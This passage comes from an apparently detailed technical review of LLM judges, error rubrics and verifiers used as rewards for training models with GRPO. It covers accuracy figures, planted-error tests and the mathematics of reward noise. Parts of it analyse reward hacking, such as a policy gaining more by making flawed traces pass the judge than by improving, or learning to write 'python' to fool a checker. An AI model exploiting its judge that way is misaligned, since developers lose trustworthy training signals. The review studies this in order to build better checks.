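| Chemical engineering | 67.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% |

On full traces, the rubric lowered balanced accuracy in every field. In coding, the judge rejected 39 of the 41 wrong traces and 31 of the 32 right ones, close to the calculated result for an error-prone judge with a long list. Some prompts were also too long for the model and the researchers had to cut them, so the traces' length may not be the only cause.

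The results don't include a comparison with a judge that reads the compressed trace without a rubric. Compression removes false starts and leaves a short argument, which might be easier to judge even without a list of errors. Until someone runs that test, we can only attribute the improvement to the compression and the rubric together.

Another variant tried to reduce false alarms by having the judge recheck and confirm the items it had applied after the second pass. The judge then accepted more of the correct traces, with 73 of 93 in mathematics instead of 52, and 45 of 55 in chemical engineering instead of 33. But in mathematics it also withdrew most of its correct rejections, and caught four wrong traces instead of 19. Balanced accuracy fell to 60.1% in coding, 45.7% in mathematics and 65.7% in chemical engineering.

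The judge was inconsistent when it checked its findings a second time with the same prompt. In chemical engineering, it dropped 34 of the 85 wrong traces it had caught. Many of its matches between traces and taxonomy items were evidently borderline, and the repeated prompt gave it no better way to tell good matches from bad ones.

### Where the rubric didn't help

The choice of model also matters. When Weir and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to write and apply the rubrics, balanced accuracy fell from 63.4% to 53.6% in coding, the field where Claude had gained most. Qwen's balanced accuracy rose slightly in mathematics, from 52.6% to 54.4%, and more in chemical engineering, from 60.0% to 67.4%. In chemical engineering, it caught only 27% of wrong traces without the rubric and 48% with it.

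Qwen was better than Claude at judging code without a rubric, so it had less to gain, but that doesn't explain a loss of ten points. Because Qwen both wrote and applied its rubric, the rubric may have been worse, or Qwen may have applied a good rubric badly. Swapping the rubrics between the two models would help separate these explanations.

In philosophy and psychology, where the labels were unreliable and balanced accuracy barely changed, the rubric still made the judge stricter. Specificity rose from 22.5% to 34.3%, while F0.5 fell from 82.1 to 77.2.

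In every field, the judge caught a smaller share of the wrong traces used to build the rubrics than of new wrong traces, by 16 to 20 percentage points. The first group should have been the easiest to catch, because the listed errors came from them.

Balanced accuracy was similar on old and new traces, which Weir and colleagues take as a sign that the rubrics generalise well. But if the judge rejected traces because it recognised the listed errors, it should have done better on the old ones. The new chemical engineering traces were somewhat easier, since the judge without a rubric also caught more of them (78% against 68%), but there was no such difference in coding. These numbers fit a more modest explanation, that a long list of possible mistakes makes the judge more likely to reject traces in general, and some of the extra rejections are correct. The rubrics would then still be useful for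 classification, but their individual items would be a poor guide to what had gone wrong.

### Turning suspicions into questions

Wan and colleagues built DeepVerifier around their taxonomy of research-agent failures. It treats a match with the taxonomy as a reason to investigate, but not as enough reason to fail the answer.

Suppose an agent had to find a researcher's earliest publication and took the answer from a short biography on a conference website. DeepVerifier first summarises the agent's run, listing the sources the agent visited at each step and what it found there. It then compares the summary with the taxonomy and pairs each suspicious behaviour with a possible error; for example, it might link the use of a conference biography to the error of consulting the wrong evidence. Next it writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each tied to a source, such as whether the researcher's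 own publication list includes anything earlier. A second agent, which can search the web and run code, answers them. Finally, a judge reads the summary, the suspicions and the answers, and scores the original answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct).

An unfounded suspicion adds only one question here, whereas under the any-item rule it fails the whole trace. The questions are also easier than the original task. When Wan and colleagues asked an agent to verify an answer without breaking the job down, it tended to solve the task again from the start and repeat the same mistakes.

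They tested DeepVerifier on an agent's runs on web-browsing tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and compared it with two reduced versions. The published percentages correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones:

| Version | F1 for rejecting wrong answers | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 73.2 | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Without breaking the task into questions | 61.5 | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
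| Without looking up evidence | 25.0 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

Looking things up made the largest difference. Without it, the judge noticed obvious breakdowns but accepted confident, baseless claims. An LLM judge that only reads a trace, as in the method of Weir and colleagues, can't check such claims either, except against its existing knowledge.

The benefit of breaking the task into questions is smaller than the F1 scores suggest. The full version caught ten more wrong answers but rejected seven more right ones, so it judged three more of the 90 answers correctly. Its balanced accuracy was about 75%, compared with 71% for the version without questions. The experiment also removes the questions and the taxonomy together, so an agent that wrote its own questions without seeing a taxonomy might have done as well.

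Wan and colleagues also gave DeepVerifier's criticisms to the agent and let it try again. Accuracy on the full GAIA set rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% by the fourth round, then fell to about 59%. In the early rounds, the agent mostly corrected wrong answers. In later rounds, fewer wrong answers were left to correct, but the verifier still rejected some right answers, and the agent sometimes replaced them with wrong ones.

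The approach suits research tasks, where a doubtful claim usually has a source to consult. The nearest equivalent for a flawed step in a proof would be a calculation or a counterexample, and for an argument in philosophy there may be nothing to look up.

### Planting errors to test the judge

All these experiments score a judge by whether a rejected trace had a wrong final answer. A judge can therefore get credit even when it rejects a trace for a bad reason. Researchers can avoid this by planting a known error in sound reasoning and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

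Testing a judge on sound reasoning matters as much as testing it on flawed copies. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, made 100 correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent and planted single faults in copies of them, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the 300 faulty runs but also flagged all 100 sound ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the sound ones when told to check each step.

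Mohammadi recommends reporting a judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the originals. The difference was about zero for the small judge and 0.83 for the larger one. When the larger model saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it still flagged 61% of the faults, but the difference was only 0.16 because it also flagged about 45% of the originals. This tendency to flag runs whether or not they contain a fault also makes specificity alone a poor measure of an error rubric.

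The instructions also mattered, which gives some support to the idea behind a checklist. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. On these faults, the larger model's difference was 0.69 when it could see every step but was asked only about the reply, and it rose to 1.00 when the model was told to check each step. The instructions hardly helped with promises that the researcher had added to the reply, though. The judge caught one of the four promises every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts.

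Mathematics needs a further control, because a judge may work out the final answer itself and ignore the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) makes five versions of each of 720 solutions. Some have an error in the reasoning but a correct final answer, and in another only the final answer is wrong. A judge that accepts the original but rejects a version with a bad step and a correct answer must have read the steps. Weir and colleagues' experiment lacks this control. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tests judges of medical agents, pairs originals with faulty copies and also rates the potential harm of each planted error, so that missing a dangerous error can count more than missing a trivial one.

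The most detailed test of this kind concerns software security. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* introduces VERA, a system that checks how a model reached its verdict on a piece of code. The model must explain itself in a structured record rather than free prose, listing the relevant variables, each operation on them, the order of events and the conclusion. If it reports that a program uses memory after releasing it, the record must show where the program allocated the memory, released it and used it again.

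VERA checks the record in eight stages, one for each class of error in its taxonomy. Ordinary programs do most of the checks by comparing the record with the code. A language model does those that depend on interpretation, mainly checks for unsupported assumptions and for failures to account for two names that refer to the same piece of memory.

The researchers tested these checks with 13 operators that plant errors in records, for example by deleting a step, reversing the order of two events or flipping the verdict. They compared VERA with language models that performed all eight checks themselves. The table gives the range across five kinds of security flaw, with false alarms in brackets. A false alarm means that a check responded to a record with a different kind of planted error.

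| Planted error | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 59–71% (0%) | 10–44% (2–11%) | 63–79% (19–35%) | 94–100% (0–1%) |
| Wrong change or order | 100% (1–5%) | 0–50% (5–16%) | 62–91% (12–38%) | 100% (0–1%) |
| Undeclared execution path | 100% (0%) | 68–75% (0–3%) | 42–64% (6–16%) | 99–100% (9–26%) |
| Verdict contradicts reasoning | 100% (0–2%) | 86–100% (0%) | 75–94% (4–10%) | 89–100% (14–19%) |

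Three judges with the same instructions behaved very differently, which is a warning for anyone who tests a rubric with one judge and trains with another. GPT-4.1 raised few false alarms and missed many errors, DeepSeek-V3 caught more but raised more false alarms, and Mistral caught nearly everything. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* attributes Mistral's success to flagging too much. The figures support this for the last two rows, but not for the first two, where Mistral matched or beat VERA with almost no false alarms. (The paper's text also credits VERA with catching 91.5% of missing steps, which doesn't fit the 59% to 71% in its own table.)

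GPT-4.1 did worst on missing steps and misordered events. The researchers suggest that fluent text hides gaps, making an absent step harder for a language model to detect than a false statement. If that is right, items such as "fails to check the boundary case" will be harder to apply than items that describe something visible in the trace. Neither approach reliably caught unsupported assumptions. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, VERA caught only 20% to 47% of them.

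The planted errors favour VERA to some extent, because the same structured record defines both what its programs check and what the operators can break. The researchers defend the operators by saying that they cover the flaws other models found in real records.

VERA also found about as many flaws in reasoning that led to right verdicts as in reasoning that led to wrong ones. It flagged incorrect changes or ordering in 39% of both groups, and contradictions between reasoning and verdict in 64% of records with right verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones. A rule that failed a record whenever any of these checks flagged it would fail most records and hardly separate right verdicts from wrong ones. This is why Weir and colleagues try to limit their rubric to errors that make the answer wrong. A developer who cares about sound reasoning for its own sake would want the rubric to include the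 other flaws too.

### Comparing judges with people

Planted errors have exact labels, but they are artificial. The alternative is to have people mark real work. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this for investment banking in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, using spreadsheets, presentations and reports that AI agents had produced for 24 tasks. Two practising bankers independently decided whether the work met each of 2,464 criteria. They agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The resulting benchmark for judges is called BankerVerifierBench.

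Because the work met about two-thirds of the criteria, Dücker and colleagues score judges by how well they find the unmet ones. Their judge, Gandalf, can open the files, run code on them and select what to inspect. With the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash, it reached an F1 of 86.4 and cost $9.81 for the whole benchmark. Another judge, which extracts the files' contents as text and judges each criterion separately, scored 85.2 with the same model and cost $46.73.

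Gandalf was wrong on 9.2% of criteria overall, but its error rate varied widely with the kind of check. It was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that checked a stated figure, 7.0% of those that required a calculation and 15.4% of those that required tracing a value from one file or sheet to another. Error rates on the items of an error rubric probably vary in the same way. A judge might find a wrong formula more reliably than an assumption that conflicts with something twenty steps earlier. Under the any-item rule, a few unreliable items can make the overall verdict wrong even when the judge is right about the rest.

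Written guidance had a similar effect to the rubric. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf a page of banking conventions, it found slightly more of the unmet criteria but raised more false alarms, with no measurable gain in F1. Many of the criteria already stated the expected value, so the conventions added little. An error rubric might help more in a field the judge knows less well.

The evidence favours giving a judge a short list of criteria at a time, which is another reason to filter by keyword, but it doesn't show that every item needs a separate call. Gandalf's F1 rose from 85.8 with 64 criteria per session to 88.0 with 16, then fell slightly to 87.0 with four, while the cost rose from about $10 to $72. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on whether responses follow instructions, found that judging one criterion at a time beat judging a whole checklist, and that explicit reasoning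 before the verdict also helped. Peng and colleagues found that batching criteria saved money but reduced accuracy.

Using a stronger model as the judge may mainly exchange one kind of mistake for the other. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human ones on 140 runs of a web-browsing agent. When they replaced GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.2 in an existing judge, the share of failed runs it counted as successes fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

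Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, passed only 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. It writes a separate rubric for each task before it sees what the agent did, because they found that a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step fits the criteria to the agent's behaviour. They also try to keep criteria from overlapping, so that one early mistake isn't penalised several times. This matters when a judge adds up points, as theirs does for part of its assessment, but not under the any-item rule, where a single penalty fails the trace.

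Some of the disagreement between the Universal Verifier and human annotators came from human error. In a second set of runs, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success after reading the verifier's reasons, nearly always because it had identified a failure they had missed. Human labels seem to err towards leniency when the work is long.

A high score on any of these tests doesn't guarantee a good reward. Dücker and colleagues note that they didn't test whether a more accurate judge produces a better-trained agent. During training, the policy changes in response to the judge's verdicts, and so does the share of traces that are flawed.

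## Turning verdicts into a reward

After checking a trace, the judge has a list of errors, which may be empty, but GRPO needs a single number. The two common ways to convert the list into a number can push the policy in opposite directions.

### Two reward rules

Weir and colleagues use the simpler rule, which takes the any-item verdict as the reward: 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The other rule adds up points. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, train with the formula from HealthBench:

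$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $j$ describes the answer and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Weights are positive for criteria that describe what an answer should contain and negative for those that describe errors. A complete answer with no errors scores 1, and an answer scores below zero if its penalties for errors outweigh the credit it earns.

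This formula doesn't work for a pure error rubric because, with no positive weights, the denominator is zero. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this by phrasing pitfalls positively, so that every weight is positive. They weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9, so falling into a pitfall lowers the score almost as much as missing an essential point. They also tried giving the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall rating. That worked best overall, and they warn that fixed weights can be brittle.

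Suppose we rewrote a 250-item error rubric this way, with equal weights. A trace with one error would score 0.996 and a trace with five would score 0.98. Those look nearly identical, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so only the relative differences matter. Here is a group of eight traces under both rules:

| Traces | Any-item reward | Advantage | Weighted reward | Advantage |
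|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with no errors | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.04 |
| 3 with one error | 0 | −0.58 | 0.996 | +0.58 |
| 3 with five errors | 0 | −0.58 | 0.980 | −1.27 |

The any-item rule gives a trace with one error the same reward as a trace with five. The weighted sum gives the one-error trace a higher reward, but training then makes that trace more likely because it scores above the group's average. If the one error is catastrophic, as every item in an error rubric is supposed to be, training reinforces a wrong answer. The weighted sum seems more sensible for a medical reply that omits one minor warning.

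Under the any-item rule, a weak policy may learn nothing from a prompt, because if all eight traces contain errors, they all get 0. A weighted sum would still score a trace with one error above a trace with five, which could help the policy reach its first sound trace. But the sum depends on how many errors the judge counts, and when rubric items overlap, one mistake can be counted four times.

### One wrong approval in a group of eight

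Suppose the policy writes eight traces, two of them sound, and a judge scores them under the any-item rule. The judge passes one sound trace, wrongly rejects the other, and wrongly passes one flawed trace. Two of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Traces | Judge's verdict | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
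| 1 sound | Pass | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 sound | Fail | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 flawed | Pass | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 flawed | Fail | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the flawed trace as strongly as the sound one, and discourages the rejected sound trace as much as the five bad ones.

The group still provides some useful signal. The sound traces have an average advantage of +0.58 and the flawed ones −0.19, a gap of 0.77. With a perfect check, the gap would be 2.31, so this judge preserves exactly a third of the signal. That fraction is the difference between the judge's pass rates, which were 1/2 for sound traces and 1/6 for flawed ones.

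### How much signal survives

The same subtraction works in general. Let $p$ be the policy's true accuracy, meaning the share of its traces that are sound. Let $s$ be the chance that the judge passes a sound trace and $m$ the chance that it passes a flawed one. The expected reward is

$$E[r] = ps + (1-p)m = m + p(s - m)$$

The leading $m$ is a constant that every trace receives on average, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The remaining term is $p(s - m)$. If the policy improves by ten percentage points, the expected reward rises by 0.1 with a perfect judge but by only 0.02 with a judge for which $s - m = 0.2$.

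Statisticians call $s - m$ Youden's index. It is also easy to get from balanced accuracy, which is the average of $s$ and $1 - m$:

$$s - m = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

A judge that tosses a coin therefore has a signal of zero.

By this measure, the detection results of Weir and colleagues look weaker. In mathematics, the rubric raises balanced accuracy from 53.8% to 58.6%, which more than doubles the signal, from 0.076 to 0.172. But the judge still provides less than a fifth of the signal a perfect check would. In coding the signal rises from 0.122 to 0.354, and in chemical engineering from 0.358 to 0.424.

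The mathematics figures are also very uncertain. The test set has only 31 wrong traces, so 0.076 is about one standard error from zero, and the plain judge may have had no useful signal. Both figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging DeepSeek-R1's traces. It read the full traces when judging without the rubric and compressed versions when judging with it. The training runs used a cheaper judge, Amazon Nova Lite, on a different model's uncompressed traces.

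The derivation assumes that $s$ and $m$ stay fixed, which means that the judge's errors have nothing to do with anything the policy can control. If they can change, a small change in expected reward has three parts:

$$\Delta E[r] = (s-m)\,\Delta p + p\,\Delta s + (1-p)\,\Delta m$$

The last term rewards the policy for making its flawed traces more likely to pass the judge. For a policy that is right 10% of the time and a judge with a signal of 0.172, raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds about 0.017 to the expected reward. Raising the chance that a flawed trace passes by ten points adds 0.09, about five times as much. This incentive exists whenever there is a way to get more flawed traces past the judge, though training may not find it.

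### What GRPO's scaling changes

So far this leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out its effect. The average advantage of a sound trace minus that of a flawed one is

$$\frac{s - m}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q = m + p(s-m)$ is the share of traces the judge passes. The division can't reverse the sign, so a judge that is better than chance still pushes the right way. But it magnifies the verdicts of a judge that passes almost everything or almost nothing, because such verdicts vary little.

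Dividing by $\sigma$ narrows the rubric's lead. On the mathematics test set, the plain judge passed about 90% of the traces, so $\sigma$ was 0.31 and the gap in advantages would be about 0.25. The judge with the rubric passed about half, so $\sigma$ was 0.50 and the gap would be 0.34. The rubric therefore multiplies the raw signal by 2.3 but the scaled signal by only 1.4. A perfect check would give a gap of 2.31 on the same mix of traces. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that developers who leave out the division, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.5, get the plain $s - m$.

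Rad and colleagues go on to ask where training ends up. In the simplest version of their model, where each answer is just good or bad, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{s-m}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate. If $s - m$ is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy unlearns what it knew. They sum this up as "rate, not fate": a noisy but informative judge leads to the same place as a perfect one, only later. A signal of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. By the same rough rule, 0.172 would take about six times as many and 0.076 about thirteen times. When $p$ is zero nothing happens, whatever the judge does, because there are no sound traces to reinforce.

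False alarms, where the judge rejects a sound trace, slow learning late in training. If there are any, the error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, rather than $1/t^2$. Reaching 0.1% errors then takes ten times as many total steps as reaching 1%, instead of about three times.

### Flipping rewards on purpose

Researchers can test this by deliberately corrupting the rewards on a task with a reliable check. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and varied both error rates. Accuracy rose when $s - m$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

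But the noisy runs didn't catch up within the experiment's two passes over the data, so slower learning still gives a worse result when the training budget is fixed. In the comparison that Gupta and Joshi extract, the clean run scored 20.8. With $s - m$ at 0.3, a run with mostly false alarms scored 16.0 and one with mostly missed errors scored 14.6.

GRPO's scaling may explain part of the difference between those two runs. Suppose a fifth of the traces are sound. A strict judge with $s = 0.4$ and $m = 0.1$ passes 16% of them, and a lenient one with $s = 0.9$ and $m = 0.6$ passes 66%. The signal, $s - m$, is 0.3 for both, but after scaling the gap is 0.82 for the strict judge and 0.63 for the lenient one. On hard problems, then, it seems useful that an error rubric misses fewer errors, even though it raises more false alarms. On easy problems, where most traces are sound, the lenient judge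 has the larger gap after scaling.

How the errors are spread also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems with three unit tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, for each prompt, they reversed every test result for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point from the 0.890 reached without reversals, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

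Spreading the same error rate over individual answers did more damage:

| Noise at a rate of 10% | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Reverse all results for a group | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Reverse all results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Reverse one test result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.852 |

The expected reward is the same function of the clean reward in all three noisy runs, so the derivation above can't explain their different results, which come from how the noise acts within a group. Reversing a whole group negates every advantage, but this happens only one time in ten, so the average advantage is still 80% of the clean one. Reversing single answers scrambles the ranking within the group. An LLM judge reads traces one at a time, so its errors are probably more like single-answer noise, the more harmful kind, though it may also misread a problem and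 get the whole group wrong. The runs with single-answer noise had only two seeds each, so the effect sizes are approximate.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of what was correct, but the smaller judge's approvals were less reliable. This fits the idea that missed errors do the most harm, although there was only one run per judge and the judges differ in other ways.

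### When the same error keeps coming back

Randomly flipped rewards are easier to handle than a real judge's errors, because random flips are independent across traces, while a real judge repeats a mistake whenever the same pattern appears.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of long decimals. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement, as did false alarms tied to a feature of the answer. For example, a checker that rejected every answer written in English rejected almost everything at first, but one model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese and training recovered.

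Missed errors did much more damage when they were tied to a feature of the answer, because the policy could learn to produce that feature. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. Error rates measured before training didn't predict this damage well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer began with fewer missed errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but trained a worse policy.

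Repeated errors can do harm without any such trick. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers could come within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. Once these were removed, training on wrong answers lowered scores on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 9.0 points and did no better than rewarding the policy for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over several benchmarks.

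Applying the derivation to one problem at a time explains this. On a problem with a wrong key, $s$ is zero because no right answer matches the key, and $m$ is above zero because some wrong answers match it. So $s - m$ is negative on that problem, however high its average is over all problems. The wrong keys in this experiment came from the same model that was then trained, so matches were common.

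An error rubric can produce the same pattern if one of its items counts a legitimate method as an error. On problems where that method is the natural approach, the reward trains the policy to avoid it. The problem would barely show up in a test set of a few dozen traces.

Real human errors were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

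### Why the studies seem to disagree

One group of researchers concludes that an imperfect check is good enough, while another concludes that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this conflict disappears if we distinguish random flips from errors that follow the model's own mistakes.

The distinction fits the experiments above but leaves some results unexplained. In 2025 experiments covered by the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $s - m$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. The survey also cites a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Those thresholds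 don't transfer directly because accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, but none of the judges Weir and colleagues tested in their three technical fields reached 81%.

A developer also can't simply correct for known error rates. Replacing $r$ with $(r - m)/(s - m)$ gives the right reward on average, but GRPO's centring and scaling cancel the change, so researchers apply such corrections after those steps. Dividing by a signal of 0.172 also magnifies the random part of the reward almost sixfold. Zhu and Kang found that a correction of this kind didn't help with wrong answer keys.

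A model can also improve when its rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why, and the gains mostly didn't carry over to other model families. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. When a Qwen model improves under a judge's rewards, the judge may therefore have contributed little, and a comparison run with random rewards would help show how much.

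### Cheap judges

Real judges make both random and repeated errors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues screened 52 judges and chose 12 to train Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions. They measured how often each judge agreed with three expensive reference judges, which also scored the trained models.

Agreement with the reference judges helped to identify very bad judges but was a poor guide among better ones. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions, and the smallest policy trained with it ended up well below where it had started. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on the full medical set, against 0.46 with Grok. The contrast was starkest between two judges that both had an F1 of about 0.76 on the hard questions. Training with Gemma 4 26B produced one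 of the best policies, while training with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, which judged its own successor's answers, left the policy worse than before training.

This may be partly because training doesn't use F1 as its signal. If 60% of criteria are met, a judge that marks every criterion as met has an F1 of 0.75 but gives training no signal. F1 also counts all criteria equally, while the reward weights them, and GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

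In a pricing test, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Policies trained with Gemma as the judge averaged one point below the best policy in each comparison. But the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, didn't repeat runs with controlled seeds, and never trained a policy with a reference judge.

 These results are for weighted sums and may not carry over to error rubrics. A weighted sum averages out a judge's false alarms, while under the any-item rule a single one decides the reward. Take a rubric of 20 items and a judge that catches 80% of real errors and wrongly applies 5% of the other items, independently:

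| Trace | Chance of passing, any-item rule | Average weighted reward | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 36% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| One error | 8% | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Five errors | Under 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The weighted sum very reliably distinguishes traces with five errors from traces with none. It barely distinguishes one error from none, because the difference in scores is smaller than their spread. The any-item rule does this better on average, but it rejects nearly two-thirds of the sound traces. A cheap judge that can grade many small criteria well enough may still be too unreliable to find the one error that matters.

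### Rewards that express doubt

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how sure the judge was. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) instead uses the judge's probability that the answer is correct as the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrate this probability, adjusting it so that, for example, about 80% of answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct.

Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" without writing anything. They ask in both orders and average the results, to cancel any preference for the option listed first. Then they fit two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and freeze them. (Their abstract mentions about a hundred labels, which was enough in tests outside training.) They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems four times, changing only the reward,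 and compared the results with the untrained model:

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same underlying model, ordinary output probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward run gained almost nothing, so the improvement came from the judge's scores. The policy trained with the judge was not statistically different from the one trained on the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. The benefit of the special judge over ordinary output probabilities is less clear. Its calibration error on the policy's own answers was about half as large, 0.074 against 0.141, but the 1.3-point difference between the trained policies could be due to chance. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge had little to rank in those groups.

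The judge was also about fifteen times the size of the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself, which made the setting favourable. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, with a reward that gave partial credit for correct steps, accuracy reached 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer key. The judge had become overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17% were. The average reward was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. The derivation covers graded rewards like these if $s$ and $m$ stand for the two averages, which gives a signal of 0.32.

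An error rubric's verdict can be weak evidence of correctness. In the mathematics test of Weir and colleagues, 81% of the traces that the judge passed were right, but so were 68% of those it rejected. A calibrated reward would therefore be 0.81 for a pass and 0.68 for a fail. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these values would train the policy exactly as 1 and 0 do. Without that division, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, the updates would be about an eighth as large as with 1 and 0, which better reflects how weak the evidence is.

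## Training results and the gap to verifiable rewards

Weir and colleagues trained the same small model with each of three rewards to find out how well an error rubric works as a reward. In mathematics, the policy trained with an error rubric finished 0.9 percentage points behind the one trained with an answer key. The gap is small, but the experiment was too small to measure it well.

### One policy and three rewards

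The policy was Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with four billion parameters. Weir and colleagues first fine-tuned it to reproduce written solutions to 1,600 problems, in a single pass through the data. They then ran reinforcement learning on 1,400 other problems using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups in which every answer got the same reward. They ran both stages separately for mathematics and coding.

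The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of school and competition problems, and responses could be up to 5,120 tokens (word pieces) long. Each of the three rewards was either 1 or 0:

- With the answer key, a program called Math-Verify compared the final answer with the correct one.
- With the plain judge, the inexpensive model Amazon Nova Lite decided whether the response was likely to be correct.
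- With the rubric, Nova Lite checked the response against a list of errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from about 200 of the policy's own failures.

Training with the rubric wasn't much slower than training with the other two rewards. This table shows how the policies did on 340 problems not used in training. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Problems solved |
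|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.5% | 19 |
| Plain judge | 10.5% | 36 |
| Rubric | 15.2% | 52 |
| Answer key | 16.1% | 55 |

Reinforcement learning with the answer key added 10.6 points. Training with the rubric achieved 92% of that gain, and training with the plain judge achieved 47%. In their abstract, Weir and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage over the plain judge as +45%, which is the relative increase from the plain judge's 10.5% to the rubric's 15.2%.

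### What 340 problems can show

The gap between the rubric and the answer key comes down to about three problems. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the uncertainty looks like this:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric vs fine-tuning only | +9.7 | 2.3 | +5.2 to +14.2 |
| Rubric vs plain judge | +4.7 | 2.6 | −0.3 to +9.7 |
| Rubric vs answer key | −0.9 | 2.8 | −6.4 to +4.6 |

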